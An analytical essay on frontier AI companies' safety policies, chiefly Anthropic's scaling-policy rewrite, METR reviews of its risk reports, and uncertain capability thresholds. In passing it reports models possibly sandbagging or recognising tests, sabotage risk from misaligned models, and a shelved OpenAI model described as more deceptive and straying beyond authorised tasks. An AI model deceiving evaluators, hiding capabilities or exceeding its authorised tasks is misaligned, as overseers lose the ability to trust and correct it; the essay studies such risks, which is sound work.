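Companies' rules about one another's models make the remaining risk harder to see. When a model reaches a misuse trigger, Google DeepMind may consider whether similar models with few safeguards are already available, in which case releasing its own would add little risk. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards for the same reason if, among other conditions, it says so publicly and stays more protective than its rival. Each company may be right about how much risk it adds, but if they all reason this way, the overall risk can still grow with no company responsible for the total. Anthropic's 2026 policy at least requires reports on the combined risk of all its deployed models.

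### Whether the risk is really that high

Defenders can answer that 0.1 percent far overstates the risk from a model that lacks the dangerous capability. If a model can't escape control or help anyone make a weapon, releasing it thirty times doesn't change that. On this view, the risk below the trigger comes almost entirely from mistakes in testing, which careful developers can make rare.

AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies, gives a more mixed assessment in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It judges that models below OpenAI's High trigger for self-improvement are not frightening in that area. It is more concerned about cyber, because OpenAI's trigger requires a model to automate attacks, and a model might greatly strengthen human hackers before it can do that. Even so, it considers misuse relatively low-stakes when a company keeps control of its model and can withdraw it.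 Small-scale misuse would probably happen first, and people would notice.

OpenAI's April 2025 reassurance did not hold for long. Even then, the company said it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create meaningful risks of severe harm. By June its models were approaching the High trigger for biology, and in September 2026 it judged that Astra had reached Critical on cyber. An argument that current models are too weak to cause a catastrophe has to be made again for each generation, and by late 2026 OpenAI could no longer make it for its most capable model's hacking skills. This doesn't show that the models of early 2025 were dangerous.

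The record so far cannot settle how large the risk is either. If the risk of a catastrophe were 0.1 percent per release, the chance of getting through thirty releases without one would be 97 percent. If the risk were 1 percent, the chance would still be 74 percent. Thirty uneventful releases would therefore favour the lower figure by only about 1.3 to 1. People would need about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident, from the record alone, that the risk was below 0.1 percent.

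Researchers could get better evidence by retesting models that companies had placed below a trigger, using tools and methods developed since the models' release. OpenAI says it treats any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do, so later tests could reveal more capability. If many of these models would now reach the trigger, the original findings were unreliable, which would support the critics. The results would support the defenders if nearly all the models stayed well below it.

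Smaller incidents are informative too, because AI Lab Watch's argument depends on people noticing them and acting in time. If a developer regularly caught misuse early and withdrew or restricted the model before anyone suffered much harm, that would be good reason to trust this approach. In the Hugging Face case, the test continued after a warning, which counts against the approach. We can't tell from one incident how common this is, so companies would have to publish their near misses, along with what their staff knew and when.

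It would also help to know how much dangerous assistance a model gives just below a trigger. AI Lab Watch points out that OpenAI's biology trigger doesn't specify whether a High model enables 0.01 percent of novices to create a threat or all of them. In 2023, Campos made the same complaint about METR's early example. A company could run Karnofsky's limit eval, the safe task as hard as making a weapon, with one group of novices using the model and another working without it. It could then publish how many in each group succeed. If the two groups did equally well, the company would have a strong case that the model adds little of this particular danger. If the model helped even a few novices succeed, people could debate whether the measured increase was acceptable.

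## Who carries the doubt when tests are inconclusive

Even a careful trial with novices can leave people unsure whether a model has a dangerous capability. The developer's next step then depends on its default rule, and simple arithmetic shows how much difference that rule can make.

### The same test under two rules

Suppose that, before testing, a new model has a 10 percent chance of having the dangerous capability. The test detects the capability 80 percent of the time if it is there, and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time if it isn't. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones for a real model.

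Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the capability. The test catches 80 of them and misses 20. Of the 900 models without the capability, the test wrongly flags 45 and passes 855. In total, 875 models pass and 20 of them have the capability, so the chance that a model that passes has it is still about 2.3 percent.

A developer that stops only on proof of danger would go ahead with this model. Given the same result, a second developer would stop if it required the chance that the model has the capability to be under 1 percent. To get that chance below 1 percent, the second developer would need a test that catches the capability about 91 percent of the time.

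An alarm wouldn't settle the question either. Of the test's 125 alarms, 80 (64 percent) are for models with the capability. If "proof" means 95 percent confidence, a developer that holds back only on proof of the capability would go ahead even after an alarm, while one that goes ahead only on proof of its absence would hold the model back even after a clean result. The default rule therefore determines both decisions, whatever the test result.

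The right cut-off depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the chance that the model has the capability, *H* the harm from releasing it if it does, and *C* the harm from delaying it if it doesn't. Holding the model back is better when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. A 1 percent cut-off suits someone who thinks *H* is 99 times as large as *C*. A 95 percent cut-off makes sense only if *C* is 19 times as large as *H*, which hardly anyone believes about a model that could help people make a biological weapon.

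The cost also depends on what the developer has to do when in doubt. Adding safeguards to a model that still goes on sale is usually much cheaper than halting development, so a developer could reasonably add safeguards at 2.3 percent but decline to halt at the same figure.

The result is also sensitive to the chance people start with:

| Chance before the test | Chance after a clean result | Detection rate needed to get below 1 percent |
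|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.4 percent | 53 percent |
| 10 percent | 2.3 percent | 91 percent |
| 30 percent | 8.3 percent | 98 percent |
| 50 percent | 17 percent | 99 percent |

As models improve, the starting chance probably rises, so a clean result on the same test leaves more doubt each time. A clean result on a second, independent test would reduce the 2.3 percent chance to about 0.5 percent. But if a model is deliberately underperforming, or the testers don't know how to get its best work, both tests could easily miss the same capability.

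The starting chance is a judgement, and someone who started at 2 percent would clear the model after one test. A rule that requires a chance below 1 percent can therefore be quite lenient if the developer chooses the starting figure.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic had to make a decision of this kind in May 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4. Karnofsky, who had joined the company full-time that January to work on its scaling policy, later wrote that Anthropic felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It worried that the model might help novices produce chemical or biological weapons. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to treat a model as past the threshold if it couldn't show otherwise, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards.

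By Karnofsky's account, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months later, despite a lot of work, including a well-funded randomised trial. A company waiting for proof of danger would have gone without the extra safeguards throughout that time.

This is strong evidence for the defenders' claim that a trigger can put the burden of proof on the developer. The trigger did so here because Anthropic's policy resolved doubt against the company and Anthropic followed that policy when doubt arose.

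Anthropic could act on the doubt fairly easily, though, because the safeguards were ready, and it released the model with them. Nobody learned whether it would have delayed the release if they had not been ready, which critics of the first policy had wanted to know. The safeguards still required many teams to change how they worked, and Karnofsky was unsure whether the result justified the effort. If the models lacked the capability all along, that effort went into responding to a false alarm.

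Anthropic also applied the safeguards less thoroughly than it had believed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap may well have done no harm, since few contractors are likely to want such a weapon. But it lasted about as long as Anthropic had been relying on those safeguards because it couldn't show the risk was low.

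### The grey zone

Karnofsky calls the gap between these two kinds of evidence the "grey zone". A company is in it when it can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but can't yet make a widely convincing case that the risk is high. In the illustrative calculation, a model with a 2.3 percent chance of having the capability and one with a 64 percent chance are both in the grey zone.

He thinks he was wrong to imagine in 2023 that models would cross a single line. He had hoped they would cross it early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risks, but late enough for a company's warning to have a realistic chance of persuading governments. He now expects a long period in which companies can't show that their models are safe and can't yet show that they are dangerous.

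This weakens the exception in METR's original proposal, which let a company continue past the trigger because of its rivals if it told the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. A company in the grey zone doesn't know whether its scaling is safe, so it can honestly say only that it can't demonstrate safety. A government might do little in response.

Karnofsky also doubts that a company should pause alone in the grey zone. He thinks that in the political climate of early 2026, outsiders would have thought the company was raising a false alarm, and competitors would have taken advantage. A critic could accept both claims and still want a law that makes every developer wait. Karnofsky's argument is about what one company achieves by stopping, and it doesn't show that going ahead is safe.

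Karnofsky gives an unusually frank account of how the grey zone affected Anthropic's own assessments. The old policy had triggers for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes or dramatically speed up AI research. People in the company generally understood that a model past either trigger would need security strong enough to keep out state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching these triggers within two years.

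Declaring that a model had passed a threshold could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and Karnofsky thought the public would have gained little. He felt enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked the capabilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough in time. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

Karnofsky wrote this while defending Anthropic's 2026 policy, whose drafting he had led, so he had a reason to emphasise the old policy's faults. But he was also admitting something unflattering about his employer. His account supports the critics' suspicion that a company's own evaluators have a motive not to find a capability, though it isn't evidence that the motive changed any finding.

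The pressure could change the conclusion without anyone falsifying a test. In the illustrative calculation, an evaluator could start from a 2 percent chance that the model is dangerous instead of 10 percent, or assume that the test catches 92 percent of dangerous models instead of 80 percent. Either choice would bring the estimated risk below the 1 percent limit, and an outsider would have trouble showing that the choice was unreasonable.

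A rule that resolves doubt against the developer makes this problem worse, because the developer then has more to lose by admitting doubt. The rule is easier to apply honestly when the consequence is manageable, as with the ASL-3 safeguards, or when someone without a stake in the answer decides whether the developer has met the burden of proof.

### When ruling out a capability became a matter of judgement

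Anthropic's thresholds for AI research soon raised the same difficulty. Once a model reached the lower threshold, the company's policy required an affirmative case about misalignment.

Anthropic practised making such a case before it had to. The *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025), finalised in October 2025, assessed the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had decided that the model was below the threshold, so its policy did not require the report. It asked METR and its own internal critics to review the argument as a trial of how it might be held accountable later.

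By February 2026, when Anthropic published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, such reports were no longer just practice. Since Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had warned that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached the threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still placed Opus 4.6 below the threshold but did not want to rely on those assessments alone. METR (2026) reviewed the report with access to an unredacted version, and Anthropic sent METR a revised version in March.

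Anthropic met some of the requirements its policy set for models above the trigger, while maintaining that its model was below it. This put part of the burden of doubt on the company, because it had to write out an argument that others could attack. But that duty came from a separate promise, not from the policy.

In May 2025, Anthropic treated the weapons threshold as crossed because it was unsure, but it did not do the same when it was later unsure about AI research. Anthropic could fairly reply that having difficulty ruling out that a model has crossed a threshold is different from being unable to, and that it had still done so for Opus 4.6. Even so, Anthropic decided for itself when the difficulty had become too great.

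METR, an outside reviewer, was less satisfied with Anthropic's next argument about AI research. In its first *Risk Report* (2026), from February, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim, and METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public report.

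METR's verdict means that an informed outsider thought the company hadn't met the burden of proof it had taken on. It doesn't mean that the risk was high, because an inadequate argument can still have a true conclusion. METR could publish its disagreement, but it couldn't hold back a model. Under affirmative safety as Wasil and colleagues describe it, a regulator that reached the same verdict could have held the model back.

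### Just below a factor of two

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and covering the period up to 15 July, lists ways the company's assessment of misalignment could be wrong. For example, its models might have stronger hidden capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. In the earlier calculation, either would mean that the tests catch fewer dangerous models than the company assumes.

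When in doubt, Anthropic sometimes chose the more cautious assumption. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The trading platform Webull reported that the company did this because it was uncertain, though it thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low". Anthropic was also acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for significantly helping people create, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, as it did in May 2025.

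For automated AI research, by contrast, Anthropic rated the risk as low and judged that it had not reached the threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, observed that the company was noticeably less sure of this rating because its best tests had become saturated, meaning its models now scored so well that the tests could no longer separate strong models from stronger ones.

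A saturated test gives almost no information. Suppose it flags 99 percent of models that have the dangerous capability, but also 80 percent of those that don't. If a model had a 10 percent chance of having the capability before the test, a flag raises that only to about 12 percent. The developer then has to rely on other evidence. To assess AI research capability, Anthropic looked mainly at how fast its models were improving.

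Under the policy, one way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) lists three conditions for this. Anthropic must observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, rather than causes such as more staff or computing power. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

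Anthropic had clarified in April that this meant doubling the progress of AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. The two can differ greatly, because a researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish. In informal polls that October, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, though METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence.

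In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators suggested an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic sounded less confident in the private version, which METR was able to read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

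METR used the private figures to calculate that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. This is less than 2, so Anthropic's public statement was literally true, but METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A difference of 0.03 means very little when the estimate is this uncertain.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also said that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by then, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

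These conclusions are compatible because METR describes the threshold as an early warning, which can take effect before the danger does. A company that crosses it unnoticed hasn't necessarily exposed anyone to a serious risk, but it has lost some of the time the warning was supposed to provide.

The August decision resolved doubt about AI research in the developer's favour. If Anthropic had been required to rule out a doubling, it would have had to treat the threshold as crossed, because it had called a doubling plausible in its own private report. Because it only had to decide which answer was more likely, it could reasonably conclude that the threshold had not been crossed. By contrast, the company was acting as though its models had crossed a weapons threshold.

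The uncertainty remained even with more data. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators spent more than two months examining benchmark results for unreleased models and training data, and interviewing researchers. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

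As Brinsa describes, METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of about 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed could move the estimate to anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR would have needed a range entirely below 2 to rule out a doubling, or entirely above 2 to establish one.

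Even a precise estimate would not have settled whether Anthropic had met its threshold. METR compared progress in October 2026 with Anthropic's recent pace, but the policy requires a comparison with progress made without significant help from AI. Someone also has to decide how much of the increase AI caused. METR judged that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026 it put AI's share at roughly 80 percent, but this estimate was subjective and substantially uncertain.

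Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its stated reason, that the evidence could help other developers accelerate, is a legitimate concern. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell how they would have interpreted it.

### A threshold met by expectation

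Anthropic changed its position in the filings for its planned public share offering. In October it said it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a further amendment on 10 November, which Zinner quotes, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

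The company had not concluded that a current model met the threshold. A day earlier, it had written in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a document describing the model and its tests, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are consistent because the policy allows findings based on the expected pace of progress as well as on a particular model.

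Because the policy says "observe or expect", an expected doubling was enough, and Anthropic could make the finding while the current evidence was still unclear. If the policy had required an observed doubling, the company could have waited for more results. But by the time benchmark scores show that progress has doubled, the company has already done the research that produced the faster progress. Anthropic conceded in its November filings that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it occurred.

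This supports the view that a well-worded trigger can work against delay, but it also shows how much depends on when the developer chooses to apply it. METR thought the threshold might have been crossed by 15 July, and Anthropic announced its finding almost four months later. Anthropic may have made the finding at about the right time, but if METR's suspicion was right, the company developed its models under the wrong classification for those months.

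Some observers thought the answer was clear before the final filing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold looked as though it had already been crossed. Anthropic's finding came five days after METR's publication, but that doesn't prove that METR caused it. Anthropic had another reason to be candid because it was preparing to sell shares, and investors can sue over misleading statements in a share-sale filing.

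The finding also had less serious consequences for Anthropic than one under the old policy would have had, because the company's 2026 policy does not require it to stop when it meets this threshold. That fits Karnofsky's view that companies assess risk more honestly when an unwelcome answer doesn't force them to pause. But we can't infer from the November finding how Anthropic would have judged the same evidence if a pause had been at stake.

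In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz predicts that AI companies will depart from their own rules in both directions when they make such judgements. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it stays below but obviously poses the kind of risk the rule was meant to capture. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count.

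Anthropic's record fits the second prediction better than the first. The company activated safeguards without proof of danger and wrote sabotage reports for models it had placed below the threshold. But Mowshowitz's prediction covers obviously risky models, and the risk of models in the grey zone isn't obvious to anyone. A company that judges those models by its overall impression could easily give itself the benefit of the doubt without noticing.

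Such cases will probably become more common. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 20 November 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Developers will then have to rely more on forecasts, as Anthropic did in November. Anthropic's filing did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration the company expected or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts but could not publish them, so others can't judge whether Anthropic made its finding early, late or on time.

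## Anthropic's 2026 policy: safety arguments without a binding duty to stop

Anthropic could announce in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research without having to stop anything, because it had rewritten its policy that February. It had once presented the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, contains no such promise. Anthropic had revised it four times by 8 July, when it adopted version 3.4.

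### Plans for Anthropic, recommendations for everyone

The new policy still lists capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic states what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry, but it says it can't promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally. Under those recommendations, developers would make a "strong argument" for safety, whereas earlier versions of the policy listed specific safeguards for each AI Safety Level.

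At the lowest weapons threshold, Anthropic's plan for itself nearly matches its recommendation for all developers. A model reaches this threshold if it could significantly help people with something like an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 safeguards. It recommends that every developer argue convincingly that neither its products nor the theft of its model weights would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it.

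Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its plan for itself differ most at the threshold for automated AI research. There, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive, and the possibility that the model has dangerous goals. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development work, test its models' alignment and its own safeguards, and publish the results with outside review. The plan doesn't require Anthropic to hold a model back if it can't make the strong argument.

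In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had previously presented some of these recommendations as its own commitments, including security good enough to keep state-level attackers from stealing model weights. Anthropic also dropped its lower threshold for AI research, along with the duty to write an affirmative case about misalignment once a model reached that level.

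Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of dangers, along with references to cyber operations, which the old policy had assessed without setting a formal threshold. Hacking skill alone therefore does not trigger any requirements in Anthropic's policy, though OpenAI's policy has separate triggers for it.

### An assessment of every model on sale

In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier reports covered. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, for each danger and overall, and explain whether it believes the benefits justify that risk.

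The policy requires this even for a model that has reached no threshold. An if-then commitment alone doesn't, which was the critics' original complaint.

However, the explanation can come late. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. For a riskier model used only inside the company, it has 30 days after recognising the risk to do so. Neither rule requires Anthropic to publish an argument before it starts training the next model, which is the step many critics most wanted to restrict.

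The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They may rely partly on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds less danger because other companies' systems already pose risks. If this argument plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve the report. Anthropic must also say what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

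Anthropic could therefore publish a report concluding that its models pose a high risk in absolute terms and continue anyway, provided the right people approved its reasons. METR's 2023 proposal allowed something similar as an exception for a company that had exhausted its other options, but in version 3 of Anthropic's policy this is one of the ordinary ways to reach a decision.

### When Anthropic is clearly in the lead

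Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In one, it has developed or will imminently develop a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

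The other arises if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic would then have to match their precautions and delay until it had done so. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt too, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but does not promise to delay.

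Both promises let Anthropic continue when it is unsure about its rivals. As written, they require it to delay only if it has clear evidence that its rivals are far behind or strong evidence that all of them are careful. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough about them and will have to use its judgement.

The duty can also end before Anthropic finishes its safety argument. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and needs six months to make the argument. Its rivals would catch up first, and it could then proceed without the argument.

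Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could relax if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

The old promise also had an exception, so the text never quite contained the unconditional pause that many people thought Anthropic had promised. In the first version, the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

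### Thresholds that changed within months

Critics worried in 2025 that companies would raise their thresholds as models approached them. Anthropic has changed two of version 3's thresholds since February, and neither change simply loosens or tightens the threshold.

In February, Anthropic set its higher weapons threshold at models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. In May, it changed this to models that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. The new threshold requires a more capable model, because replacing a specialist is more than significant help. But the damage now only has to be comparable to that of Covid-19, so the threshold covers weapons that the earlier wording excluded.

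The threshold for AI research changed in April and again in July. Anthropic illustrates a doubling of the rate of progress with a baseline in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain. In July, Anthropic added that it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. For example, the threshold would not be crossed if the work became so hard that the rate of progress would have halved without AI, and AI restored it to the old rate.

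Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate of progress is little evidence of that. Yet under this definition, AI could be doing half the work behind that progress without reaching the trigger. The July revision took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report, which found that the threshold had not been crossed. The revision probably didn't change that finding, because Anthropic's indicators showed progress speeding up, and the new exclusion applies only when progress isn't speeding up.

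### Karnofsky's case for the rewrite

Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year because he thought the old design had flaws, and he defended it when Anthropic published it. He didn't think current models had become very dangerous, or that Anthropic had only just realised that strong regulation was unlikely.

Karnofsky thinks the policy had worked best when it gave the company a demanding goal that it could reach. To make models resist attempts to extract help with weapons, engineers had to build filters into Anthropic's products, other staff had to deal with customers the filters wrongly blocked, and business partners had to run the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the policy.

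Preparing for the next tier of security was different because he thought it was out of reach without a long pause. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope that the threshold was far off, and the earlier urgency disappeared. He also came to suspect that the company had concentrated on a few measures to protect model weights and neglected duller security work that would have helped against many threats.

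Version 3 makes it less disruptive for the company to find that a model has crossed a threshold, which reduces the pressure that the prospect of a long pause put on its evaluators. It also adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals meant to be ambitious but achievable. Anthropic says it will grade its own progress against these goals but does not treat them as firm commitments.

Karnofsky's second reason is that he doubts a lone pause would help while companies are in the grey zone. He accepts that stopping alone to alert the world might some day be the best choice, but he doesn't want Anthropic bound to it in advance. The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each company would lose by being careful alone. Karnofsky says he doesn't think of the AI race as a coordination problem, so he supports the same change for somewhat different reasons.

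Karnofsky writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of responsible scaling policies. He and METR mainly wanted companies to work harder on safeguards, try out practices that regulators could adopt, and build agreement about the risks. But in 2023 he counted the prospect of conditional pauses in industry standards as a major benefit, and Hubinger defended the policies as pauses done right. People who accepted the policies for that reason have lost something, even if Karnofsky valued other things more. He acknowledges that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to stop.

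Karnofsky also thinks the right regulation would resemble drug approval, and the policy describes something close to it. Third parties would decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Wasil proposed nearly the same thing in 2023 and also compared it to drug approval. Karnofsky supports such a rule when an outside authority applies it to everyone, but objects to one company imposing it on itself.

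### What Anthropic gave up

Mowshowitz and other critics object that no firm barrier remains. The policy leaves the decision to Anthropic, and Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. He considers even its best standards "woefully inadequate". In November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The organisers cited the dropped promise to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

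Anthropic wrote the old barrier and could rewrite it, as it did, so the barrier was less firm than this suggests. Even so, a company that breaks or withdraws a public promise has to explain itself. Williams and Freund think that deploying a model without the promised safeguards would have drawn intense scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that called the danger unacceptable while defending the deployment.

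They were nevertheless less worried than other critics, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and fallen behind when it had to pause. It could have kept the promise but used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could have dropped the promise openly, which they prefer. Their first reaction to version 3 was rather negative, but they came to value the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, particularly for covering models used only inside the company.

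The policy still lets Anthropic justify a risky model by arguing that it adds little to the danger from other developers' models, so the temptation to do so remains. The board and the trust must now approve that argument when it matters most, which is a real but internal check.

Williams and Freund also wanted Anthropic to make more promises that it could keep whatever its rivals did. For instance, it could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or required board approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability, and neither would have put it far behind. They note that it isn't clear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the modest commitments it retained, such as maintaining ASL-3 safeguards.

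### Having to argue and having to stop

Critics of if-then commitments usually demanded both that developers argue for safety and that they stop if they can't. A rule can impose either duty without the other. For example, a factory may have to publish an assessment of its emissions but be free to keep running regardless of the results. Or an inspector may be able to close a factory whose owner never has to argue that it is safe.

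| Arrangement | What the developer must argue | Who judges the argument | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | The model is far enough from the thresholds, or it has the required safeguards | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards or a pause, subject to the exception for competitors |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | How much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify it | Anthropic's leaders, with outside review in some cases | Anthropic may still proceed |
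| Version 3.4, with a clear lead | Catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic | Delay for as long as the lead lasts |
| Affirmative safety, as Wasil and colleagues propose it | The risk is below a regulator's limit | The regulator | Development and deployment stop until the developer can manage the risk |

Version 3 calls for Anthropic to make safety arguments on more topics than the old policy did, but it requires less of the company when an argument fails. For example, METR judged in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim about automated research, and the policy did not require Anthropic to change what it did with any model.

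The policy requires outside review when a Risk Report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. At least one independent organisation must then see the full report and comment publicly. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers may criticise Anthropic freely as long as they don't disclose its secrets, but the chief executive still makes the decision.

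Version 3 partly answers the complaint that started the debate. If Anthropic sells a model that falls below every threshold, it must now explain at some point why the remaining risk is worth taking, and outsiders can examine that explanation for dangers that no threshold covers. The reports must include the dangers on Anthropic's list, and the company must disclose how it chose them.

Version 3 is a step backwards on ruling out capabilities. From October 2024, version 2 required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Version 3 requires Anthropic to discuss whether it believes it has crossed one. A company can meet that requirement while believing it is slightly less likely than not to have crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did in August, but it could hardly claim to be far from that threshold.

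The change is largest above the threshold. The old policy implicitly allowed scaling until a model reached the threshold, then required Anthropic to stop unless its safeguards were ready. Under version 3, Anthropic may usually continue past the threshold if it carries out its plans and publishes its reasons. Critics had complained that the permission to scale below the threshold was too generous. Anthropic must now justify using that permission, but it has also extended it to models the old policy would have held back. How much this matters depends on whether Anthropic would have kept its promise to stop, which nobody can now test.

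### Stops at the companies' discretion

Two companies voluntarily stopped work in the autumn of 2026. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

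On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to announce several delays. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) distinguishes a pause in releasing new frontier models from a delay in training the next generation. Anthropic had paused general releases because the filters that block misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it improved its monitoring.

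Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next-generation model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the progress by January.

No written trigger appears to have required OpenAI's stop. Deception is not among the triggers in the company's Preparedness Framework. This is not certain, because the framework also requires safeguards for models that have reached a trigger. OpenAI had rated an earlier Astra Critical on cyber, and poor alignment might have made the required safeguards inadequate. But Jain attributed the stop to the model's performance on alignment tests, not to a capability it had reached.

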